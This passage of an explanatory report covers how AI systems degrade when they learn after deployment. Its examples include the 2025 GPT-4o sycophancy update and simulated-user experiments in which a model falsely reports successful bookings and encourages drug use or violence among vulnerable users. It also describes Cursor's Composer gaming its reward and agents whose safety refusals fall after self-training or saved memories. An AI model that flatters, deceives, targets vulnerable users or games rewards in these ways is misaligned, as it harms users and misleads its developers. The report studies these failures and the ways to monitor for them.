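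The detectors used to filter AI text out of web data make mistakes. One that Visokay and colleagues evaluated found only 15% of the AI text in a non-English test set. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, 2026) proposes a score for the contamination of whole text collections instead of single documents. In a small training test, contaminated data caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm.

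Overall accuracy would be a poor warning of early collapse because it hardly changes when a model forgets something that affects one patient in a hundred. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) instead tries to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen level within a given number of training rounds. So far, the direct evidence of collapse comes from small models in loops that researchers built to study it. Visokay and colleagues measured how common AI text is on the web but did not test whether it has damaged any released model.

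### Why approval can rise while quality falls

Approval is easy to collect, but it's an imperfect measure of whether an answer helped. People rate an answer before they know its consequences, can't check everything in it, and often like to hear that they are right.

Suppose a chatbot can give a frank answer or a flattering one. Users approve of 70% of frank answers and 78% of flattering ones, but 80% of frank answers help them and only 50% of flattering ones do (invented figures). Training on approval makes flattering answers more common:

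| Invented figures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering answers | 10% | 60% |
| Approval | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Answers that help | 77% | 62% |

The developer sees approval rise by four points but doesn't see the 15-point fall in helpfulness unless it measures helpfulness separately. Retraining on the new ratings wouldn't correct the error, because those ratings also favour flattery.

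### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This happened, at least in part, in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it also endorsed harmful statements.

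OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

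OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that could block the release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

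The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs ratings that the update had used as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on it. The training and the test shared a source of error, like two sepsis systems that read the same faulty laboratory feed.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

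Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems, even when quantitative results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its shorter statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That change addresses the cause more directly than extra testing does, but long-term satisfaction is slower and harder to measure than a click. Because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, the episode can't show whether further rounds of training on ratings would have made the model worse.

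### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the feedback loop for several rounds with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked with other language models, which played the users and rated its answers. A training method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data then made well-rated answers more likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy-like talk, bookings, advice on risky actions, and politics.

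Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted it to.

All the simulated users in those runs rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from background information about their character. It gave harmful answers mainly to them and treated the others appropriately.

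An average can hide this. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 200 are vulnerable in this way (invented figures). Training raises approval among the 200 from 50% to 95%, because the chatbot now encourages 160 of them to harm themselves or others. Approval among the other 9,800 stays at 75%. Average approval rises from 74.5% to 75.4%, and 98.4% of users still get harmless answers. A release rule that required harmless answers for 98% of users would allow this version, although it gives harmful answers to four out of five vulnerable users.

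Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. The models trained on user feedback often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. The benchmark questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly:

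- Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.
- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and discouraged users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

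Harmful behaviour also increased in models from another developer with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model. But the simulated users rated answers as the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues consider the ratings plausible for at least a minority of people. They also point to a separate study in which models trained on human annotators' feedback learned to mislead the annotators about factual and programming questions.

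The GPT-4o update shows that a widely used product can become more flattering after its developer adds user approval to the training. OpenAI's accounts of the update don't compare vulnerable users with others, and the evidence that such training singles out vulnerable people comes from simulation.

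## How systems learn after deployment, and how that fails

OpenAI used ChatGPT ratings in an occasional update, which it tested and released like any other version. Some products now learn from their users several times a day, and others save notes from one task for the next without changing the model.

### Five ways to change in use

| Form of learning | What changes | How fast | Invented example |
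|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The weights | Every few months | The provider retrains the sepsis model twice a year |
| Reinforcement learning from production use | The weights | Every few hours or days | Training rewards alerts that doctors act on |
| Online weight updates | The weights | After each case or small batch | Each discharged patient's diagnosis adjusts the model |
| Adaptation during one task | The text the model is working with | Within seconds | A doctor tells a chatbot that a patient takes a drug that slows the heart, and it allows for this |
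| Stored memory | Notes or records outside the model | After each task | An agent saves a note about one patient and reads it when it assesses the next |

New weights affect every later user. A mistake made during one task normally disappears when the task ends, but stored memory can carry it into later tasks even if the weights don't change. AESIA recommends the same precautions for periodic retraining as for systems that learn automatically, but it is less certain whether memory legally counts as learning.

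### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains two of its models on what users do with their output. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

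0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only if users would accept it more than 25% of the time. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version quickly and collects responses to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. The resulting model, which RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* discussed in October 2025, makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but see fewer unwanted ones.

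Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has learned in a similar way since around March 2026, the date Daily Dose of Data Science gives for the announcement. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the test suites show no significant decline. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor gives no margins of error for these modest gains.

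Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

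Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users trying to get work done notice it. That's plausible for missing code edits, but users liked GPT-4o's flattery, and a doctor who gets no sepsis alert may never learn that one was due.

### Hostile and unrepresentative data

Some users deliberately teach a system to misbehave. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, it posted similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Some of the worst posts only repeated a user's words on command, so learning doesn't explain all of them.

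Ordinary users can also distort the data if some provide much more of it than others. Suppose intensive care treats 10% of a hospital's patients and promptly records 80% of their outcomes, while the other wards promptly record only 20%. Intensive care then supplies 31% of the promptly recorded outcomes, about three times its share of patients. An alert that learns online from these outcomes will adapt too much to the sickest patients.

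### New training overwrites old skills

A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of cases. Training on new cases changes those weights to reduce the error on the new cases. If the training data no longer includes the old cases, nothing keeps the error on them from rising. Researchers call a severe rise in this error catastrophic forgetting.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measure it with backward transfer:

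backward transfer = [(R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1))] / (T − 1)

T is the number of tasks, and R(i,j) is the performance on task j after training on task i. A negative result means that later training made earlier tasks worse. Suppose the sepsis model trains on three groups of patients in turn, and the provider measures its sensitivity at a fixed specificity of 80%:

| Invented figures | General wards | Children | Cancer patients |
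|---|---|---|---|
| After training on general wards | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| After training on children | 78% | 88% | 58% |
| After training on cancer patients | 70% | 76% | 86% |

Backward transfer is [(70 − 90) + (76 − 88)] / 2 = −16 percentage points. A provider that tested the final model only on its newest data would measure 86% and miss the decline.

### Networks can lose the ability to learn

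A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling photos of cats from photos of houses. Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes did worse.

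In another experiment, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. Its early training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated ant-like robot lost plasticity even when its surroundings didn't change. It improved for about 3 million steps, but after 20 million it failed every attempt to walk.

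In the failing networks, many units had become almost inactive, the rest had become less diverse, and the weights had often grown. Penalising large weights helped in many cases. Dohare and colleagues got the best results by continually resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values.

Later work found the same problem in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, though the larger ones first improved and declined later. The number of turns before the decline followed

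T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. By this formula, a model ten times larger lasts only about seven times longer. For a billion parameters, it predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. That prediction goes beyond the sizes they tested, but it roughly agrees with an earlier study of billion-parameter models. Smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause. None of the internal changes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured fully explained the loss.

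A sepsis model that the provider retrains twice a year gets only 20 updates in a decade, so forgetting is probably the more urgent risk. The provider can avoid both problems by training a new model from scratch on old and new data, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common practice. Doing this for a large language model can cost millions of dollars each time.

### Updates can weaken safety training

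A model's refusals of harmful requests depend on weights that later training can change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had generated their own training tasks, such as programming problems, and found that every model gave fewer safe answers after the training. The decline was gradual in two models that the researchers measured every ten training steps. The decline occurred even when the generated data contained nothing openly harmful.

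Some of these were base models, which have usually had little safety training to lose. But an agent trained to operate a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Another round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

### Memory can carry one mistake into later tasks

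An AI system can become less safe even when its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of real software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the saved strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

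In another test, the researchers gave seven language models invented records of past actions and user ratings. The models often chose whatever had earned high ratings, even when it harmed the user. In one case, a medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted unsafely in 72% of cases with the records and in none without them. Because the records were invented, the 72% doesn't estimate how often this happens in real use.

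The change can be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds far too readily. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly, raising the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

Agents can also save faulty tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that they might write a small program to solve, then a similar task that carried a security risk. Across eight models, 65.5% of runs were unsafe because the saved program was insecure or the agent used it without the necessary checks.

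Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's memory may not remove the mistake. Suppose an agent that assesses patients for sepsis sees one harmless fever after surgery and saves the lesson "fever after surgery is normal". It then recommends fewer tests for surgical patients, so doctors diagnose fewer cases of sepsis among them. If someone deletes the lesson, the agent can derive it again from these patients' records, which show fewer diagnoses because fewer patients were tested.

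Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They ran agents through ten rounds of tasks on three benchmarks with three language models. Agents that stored only records of past attempts solved 53.5% of new tasks on average, while those that stored only lessons solved 49.0%. A design that wrote lessons for each task and then discarded them solved 59.9%. The benefit of discarding lessons varied widely. On household tasks, it raised one model's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% and another's from 92.7% to 96.0%. The links they found between old and new faulty lessons don't prove that one caused the other. Even the agents with stored lessons did better than a simple agent without memory, which averaged about 41%.

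*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. But agents also vary from run to run. When rerun without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved, more than the 6.5% it failed with a list of saved lessons. Linking each lesson to the record it came from, so that the agent could check it, lowered the rate to 4.5%. Average scores rose from 79.5 without memory to 90.2 with linked lessons.

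An average can still miss skills that an agent gained with the help of memory and then lost. If an agent fails a task, solves it after ten memory updates and fails it again after twenty, backward transfer between the first and last attempts is zero. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore also compare the latest result with the best earlier one. They found substantial forgetting in many memory methods with strong overall scores.

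### Remedies and what they cost

To prevent forgetting, developers can store old examples, penalise changes to important weights or give each task its own network. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared all three on 20 tasks in which a network had to recognise handwritten digits, each task with the digits turned to a different angle:

| Method | Accuracy after one pass through the data | Backward transfer | Accuracy after five passes | Backward transfer | Training time |
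|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53% | −8 points | 43% | −40 points | 11 s |
| Penalty on important weights | 55% | −19 points | 61% | −11 points | 169 s |
| Separate small networks | 56% | 0 | 67% | 0 | 16 s |
| Stored examples (GEM) | 86% | +5 points | 89% | −2 points | 135 s |

GEM, their own method, checks whether an update would increase the error on stored examples and, if so, adjusts the update. It was the most accurate by far, but it took about 12 times as long as ordinary training. The separate networks forgot nothing, so their backward transfer was zero, but each had only a twentieth as many hidden units as a network that learned all 20 tasks. A network that never learns would also have a backward transfer of zero, so this measure isn't enough by itself.

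A simpler method, replay, mixes old examples into the new training data. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that replay with 500 stored images improved backward transfer from −96 to −45 points on a dataset with ten categories. On a dataset with 200 categories, where 500 images allow only two or three per category, backward transfer improved only from −79 to −75. A hospital that uses replay also has to keep patient records for longer. If the hospital has stopped giving preventive antibiotics since those records were made, the model learns a relation from them that no longer holds.

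The penalty method, called elastic weight consolidation, minimises

error on new data + λ × Σ importance × (new weight − old weight)²

A weight's importance reflects how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. A high λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. Penalising large weights, which helped preserve plasticity, pulls weights towards zero rather than their old values, so the two penalties can work against each other.

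A provider can also limit what the system may learn. It could let the sepsis alert's threshold move between 0.15 and 0.25 but keep the weights fixed, or require a person to approve every lesson an agent saves. These limits reduce the damage bad data can do, but they also block useful changes that fall outside them.

### A locked model also declines

Suppose a locked sepsis alert monitors 5,000 patients with sepsis a year and loses 1.5 percentage points of sensitivity each year as patients, equipment and treatment change. It misses 75 more patients in the second year than in the first, and 150 more in the third year than in the first. Over five years, it misses 750 more patients than it would have if its sensitivity had stayed at the first-year level.

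Now suppose the provider retrains the model at the start of each year after the first. Each update fully reverses the decline but has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that lowers sensitivity by 10 points. If the hospital catches faults within three months, each one causes 125 more missed patients, and the four updates cause an average of 50 in total. Retraining is then much safer than leaving the model alone. But if conditions changed so slowly that the locked model lost only 0.1 points of sensitivity a year, it would also miss 50 more patients over the five years, and retraining would have no advantage.

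Faster updates help only if reliable labels arrive quickly enough. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in American hospitals within weeks, too quickly for a model retrained every six months to keep up. An alert that learned continuously could have reacted sooner, but it would have had few confirmed diagnoses to learn from at a time when many fevers had a new cause.

### One sepsis alert at ten hospitals

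Suppose the hospital group's admissions are spread evenly over ten hospitals, each with 500 sepsis patients a year. All ten install the same approved alert, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and let it learn from local records every week. A year later, it might perform like this:

| Hospital (invented) | Local conditions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
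| 1 | Many older patients | 93% | 79% | 35 |
| 2 | Many operations | 92% | 82% | 40 |
| 3 | New bedside monitors | 91% | 81% | 45 |
| 4 | Many young adults | 92% | 84% | 40 |
| 5 | Large emergency department | 94% | 76% | 30 |
| 6 | Few changes | 90% | 80% | 50 |
| 7 | Slow laboratory | 88% | 79% | 60 |
| 8 | Cancer centre | 87% | 88% | 65 |
| 9 | A month of wrong lactate units | 85% | 78% | 75 |
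| 10 | Doctors rarely record mild sepsis | 75% | 90% | 125 |

The ten hospitals now run ten different versions of the approved product, and none is the version that passed the approval tests. Sensitivity across the group is 88.7%, above the 85% minimum in the earlier specification, even though the system at hospital 10 misses a quarter of sepsis patients. This would not show up in the hospital's own records if they left out 100 of its 125 missed cases, because its measured sensitivity would then be 375 out of 400, or 94%, as good as the best hospital's.

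The same patient can also get different results. In the simplified sepsis model, a patient with a lactate of 36, a temperature of 38.0 and a heart rate of 110 scores 0.43. At the cancer centre, suppose the weight on temperature has fallen from 1.0 to 0.2 and the constant from −4 to −4.5, because so many fevers there are harmless. The patient then scores 0.17, below the alert threshold of 0.20. The model has no input for whether a patient has cancer, so these changes apply to surgical patients too.

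Weekly learning produces 520 versions a year across the group's ten hospitals. Each hospital has about ten sepsis patients a week, far too few to show whether its latest version is better than the previous one. The provider also can't infer much about the other nine hospitals from a fault at one, so it has to investigate each separately.

Restoring the original version at every hospital would reduce the number of missed patients from 565 to 500, but hospitals 1 to 5 would lose their improvements. Restoring it only at hospitals 7 to 10 would reduce the number to 440, provided the hospitals knew their true sensitivity. The same problem could affect other products. For example, Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

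As a compromise, the provider could keep one set of weights and let each hospital adjust only its alert threshold, within tested limits. This flexibility can matter a lot, since Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds for Epic's second model. The provider would have a single model to test, but the cancer centre could reduce its false alerts only by raising the threshold for all its patients, including those without cancer.

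## Testing updates and monitoring a system in use

If all ten hospitals share one set of weights, the provider has only one new version to test at each update. Before any ward uses the new version, a release test compares it with an older one on past patients' records. Monitoring is meant to detect losses in performance that the test missed or that appear later. In both cases, the smallest detectable loss depends mainly on the number of sepsis patients.

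### Small losses that add up

Most updates improve some things and worsen others, so providers often accept a new version if a test shows that it isn't much worse than the old one. The largest loss they accept is called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the sepsis alert's provider releases an update every month, and each one lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, which is within the margin. After twelve updates, sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 78%, and the alert misses 1,100 patients a year instead of 500.

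A statistical test with a confidence rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose the margin is 2 points, the provider tests on 1,000 past sepsis cases, and the two versions disagree on 5% of them (invented figures). A new version that is truly 1 point worse would pass about 41% of the time. With 3,100 cases it would pass 80% of the time, because a larger test can more reliably show that the loss is within the margin.

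Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with. They simulated six rules for accepting updates to a medical classifier, with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. The rules that involve a test required a new version to stay within both margins and be better on at least one measure.

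Even that requirement allows a steady decline. If the sepsis alert starts at 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, an update could lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25. The next could raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Both updates meet the requirement, but together they leave the alert at 88.75% sensitivity and 78.75% specificity, worse on both measures than at the start. Feng and colleagues used this pattern for their slowly worsening versions. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last accepted version in three of their simulations.

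| Rule for accepting a version | Versions slowly get worse | Versions improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Versions trained on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Accept everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
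| Compare with every accepted version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| The same, but with more room for error after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

In the first simulation, comparing each version only with the last accepted one let through about nine updates and lowered sensitivity by seven points. Comparing with a fixed reference version keeps the total loss from exceeding the margin by much, however many updates there are, but it doesn't protect later gains. In the middle column, the versions first improved well beyond the original, and the provider could then lose most of that gain while still beating the original. Comparing with every accepted version avoids both problems.

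The stricter rules delay useful updates. When new versions improved as data grew, the alert's average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the rule that limits bad approvals, compared with 92.2% when the provider accepted every version. Feng and colleagues suggest letting an automatic rule handle quick updates and having experts do a thorough review every couple of years.

The rules also assume stable conditions. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the rule that limits bad approvals ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the unchanged first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still limit errors when the data shift.

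A fixed reference can become outdated. If changes in the hospital have lowered the original version's sensitivity to 84%, an update with 83% would pass a comparison with a 2-point margin. The provider therefore also needs an absolute minimum, such as the 85% in the earlier specification.

### Reusing the same test cases

The hospital group has about 417 sepsis patients a month, so collecting 1,000 new cases takes almost two and a half months. A provider that releases monthly updates can't test each one on 1,000 new cases and will be tempted to reuse old ones.

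Reusing test cases is misleading even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the provider tries 20 candidate versions on the same 1,000 cases, and all 20 are as good as the current version. Each measured difference from the current version has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the differences are independent, the best candidate will appear about 1.3 points better on average, by chance.

The problem gets worse when developers use each result to decide what to try next. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and, whenever a change passed, pushed the model further in that direction. With an ordinary 10% significance test each time, at least one worse version passed in 75% of the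 runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

This developer saw only whether each change had passed, so hiding the exact scores isn't enough, and the pass mark also has to be stricter. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of versions the developer could test. Since each choice can depend on all earlier results, 15 tests allow for 32,767 possible versions, and a 10% error rate shrinks to 0.0003% per test, which is so strict that few real improvements can pass.

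Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful corrections, which let later tests use a version's share of the permitted error rate if that version passes. The most effective method also requires the developer to describe an update procedure in advance, and accounts for how closely the actual updates resemble it. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, this method approved an average of 5.5 updates, compared with two for the simple correction. All the corrections kept the chance of approving a worse version at or below 10%.

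No correction can fix test cases that are out of date, though. If the hospital has opened a cancer ward since the cases were collected, a version can get a valid pass on last year's patients and still do badly on current ones.

### Watching inputs, outputs and outcomes

After release, the hospital and the provider can monitor the data entering the system, the scores and alerts it produces, or what happens to the patients.

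| What they watch | Examples | Delay | Main cost | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Median lactate, share of older patients, missing values | Minutes to days | Investigating harmless changes | A new relation between inputs and sepsis |
| Outputs | Alerts per day, spread of risk scores | Hours to months | Investigating harmless changes | Wrong alerts that replace correct ones |
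| Outcomes | Confirmed sepsis cases with and without an alert | Weeks to years | Staff time to review records | Undiagnosed cases and the effects of treatment |

Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection in their list of checks for the AI Act. An assessor would confirm that the provider monitors the data for changes and has tested how the system responds to them.

A common measure of input drift is the population stability index. It divides patients into groups and adds up the following quantity for each group:

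(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index measures how much the inputs have changed, which is a poor guide to how much harm the change does. In the earlier example, patients aged 75 and over rose from 25% to 50% of admissions, which gives an index of 0.25 × ln(2) + (−0.25) × ln(0.667), or about 0.27. Credit analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, yet the alert's sensitivity fell by only three points. The index would be zero for the hospital's change of antibiotic policy, which left the inputs as they were.

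Monitoring many inputs also produces many false alarms. If the provider tests 30 inputs every day and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 110 false alarms a year. Engineers can develop alarm fatigue, as nurses do.

Counting a system's outputs is easy and quickly reveals a sudden breakdown. The alert fires about 64 times a day across the hospital group, and that number typically varies by about seven through chance, so a day with 20 alerts is a clear sign of trouble.

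Smaller faults are harder to detect from the alert count. The unit mix-up lowered sensitivity from 90% to 80%, which removed 500 correct alerts a year, or 1.4 a day. If false alerts stayed the same, detecting that loss reliably from the count would take more than five months. The check on median lactate described earlier would reveal the mix-up within about a day.

### How many patients it takes

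Only outcomes show directly how many sepsis patients the alert finds. Suppose the hospital group wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.90 and 0.87, the result is

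n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336) / 0.03]² ≈ 670

At a sepsis rate of 5%, 670 cases require 13,400 admissions, which takes the hospital group seven weeks. During that time, the alert misses about 20 more patients than it would have at 90%. The number of cases rises steeply for smaller losses:

| Fall in sensitivity | Sepsis cases needed | Whole group, 100,000 admissions a year | One hospital, 10,000 admissions a year |
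|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| 90% to 87% | 670 | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| 90% to 89% | about 5,700 | 14 months | 11 years |

A loss of one point takes 14 months to detect, and by then a provider that updates monthly would have released more than a dozen further versions. The hospital group would notice the decline only after several losses had accumulated, and it would struggle to tell which update caused it. Monitoring therefore can't replace testing each update against a fixed reference before release.

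These times are optimistic. They assume that reviewers find every sepsis case, including those the alert missed, and they leave out the weeks that the reviews take. They also assume that the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. If it estimated the 90% from 400 cases, that estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, half the loss the hospital hopes to detect.

The calculation also assumes only one test. If the hospital tested each week's cases separately at the 5% level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

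A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checking. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87%, the hospital adds 0.262 to a running total for each sepsis patient the alert misses and subtracts 0.034 for each one it finds. These amounts come from the natural logarithms of 13%/10% and 87%/90%. The total can't go below zero. At 90%, the subtractions slightly outweigh the additions, so the total usually stays low. At 87%, it tends to rise, and the hospital investigates once it crosses a limit. With a lower limit, the hospital detects losses sooner but gets more false alarms.

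### When alerts change the outcomes

Outcomes become a biased measure of an alert's accuracy once doctors act on it. In the earlier example, successful treatment alone lowered the measured sensitivity to 84.4%. A CUSUM chart based on recorded diagnoses would therefore signal a problem even though the alert works well.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied this problem using the sepsis alert TREWS as an example. Doctors who used TREWS ordered antibiotics sooner, which changed the outcomes the model was meant to predict. One response is to monitor only untreated patients, because the alert hasn't affected their outcomes. But these patients mostly have low risk scores, so measures such as the AUC are biased when calculated for this group alone.

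Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients who have similar risk scores. If the share who develop sepsis changes from one period to the next, the risk score no longer means what it used to. This works under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors that the hospital takes into account, doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to who would develop sepsis without treatment.
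- Doctors do select patients using information that isn't in the records, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

A constant bias does not distort the measured change in risk. In an invented example, 30% of patients with a risk score of 0.30 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat those who look worst, so only 22% of the untreated patients develop it, a bias of 8 points. If the true risk rises to 40% and the bias stays the same, the rate among untreated patients rises to 32%. Both observed rates are too low, but the 10-point increase is correct.

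If doctors notice that the alert has become less reliable and rely more on their own impressions, the bias changes and can hide the increase. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, both changes happened at once, and the chance of detecting the increase dropped by 30%.

Heavy reliance on the alert can also delay detection of a change in risk. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risk changed mainly for high-risk patients, the monitoring alarm came much later, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the change also affected low-risk patients, heavy reliance made little difference.

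Retraining delayed alarms too. After a large change, the alarm typically came 80 patients later for a model that kept retraining than for a locked one. After a small change, more than half of the runs with retraining raised no alarm, often because the model had adapted before the monitor had collected enough evidence. A missing alarm is a good sign when the model has adapted. But the test is valid only if the provider uses different patients to update the model and to monitor it.

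Feng and colleagues also tried the method on records from a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm for the locked model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate. The method checks whether risk scores are still correct, but it can't recover the alert's true sensitivity. If doctors treat every patient with a high score, the hospital can check those scores only by withholding some alerts, which raises the ethical problems described earlier.

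### What practitioners report

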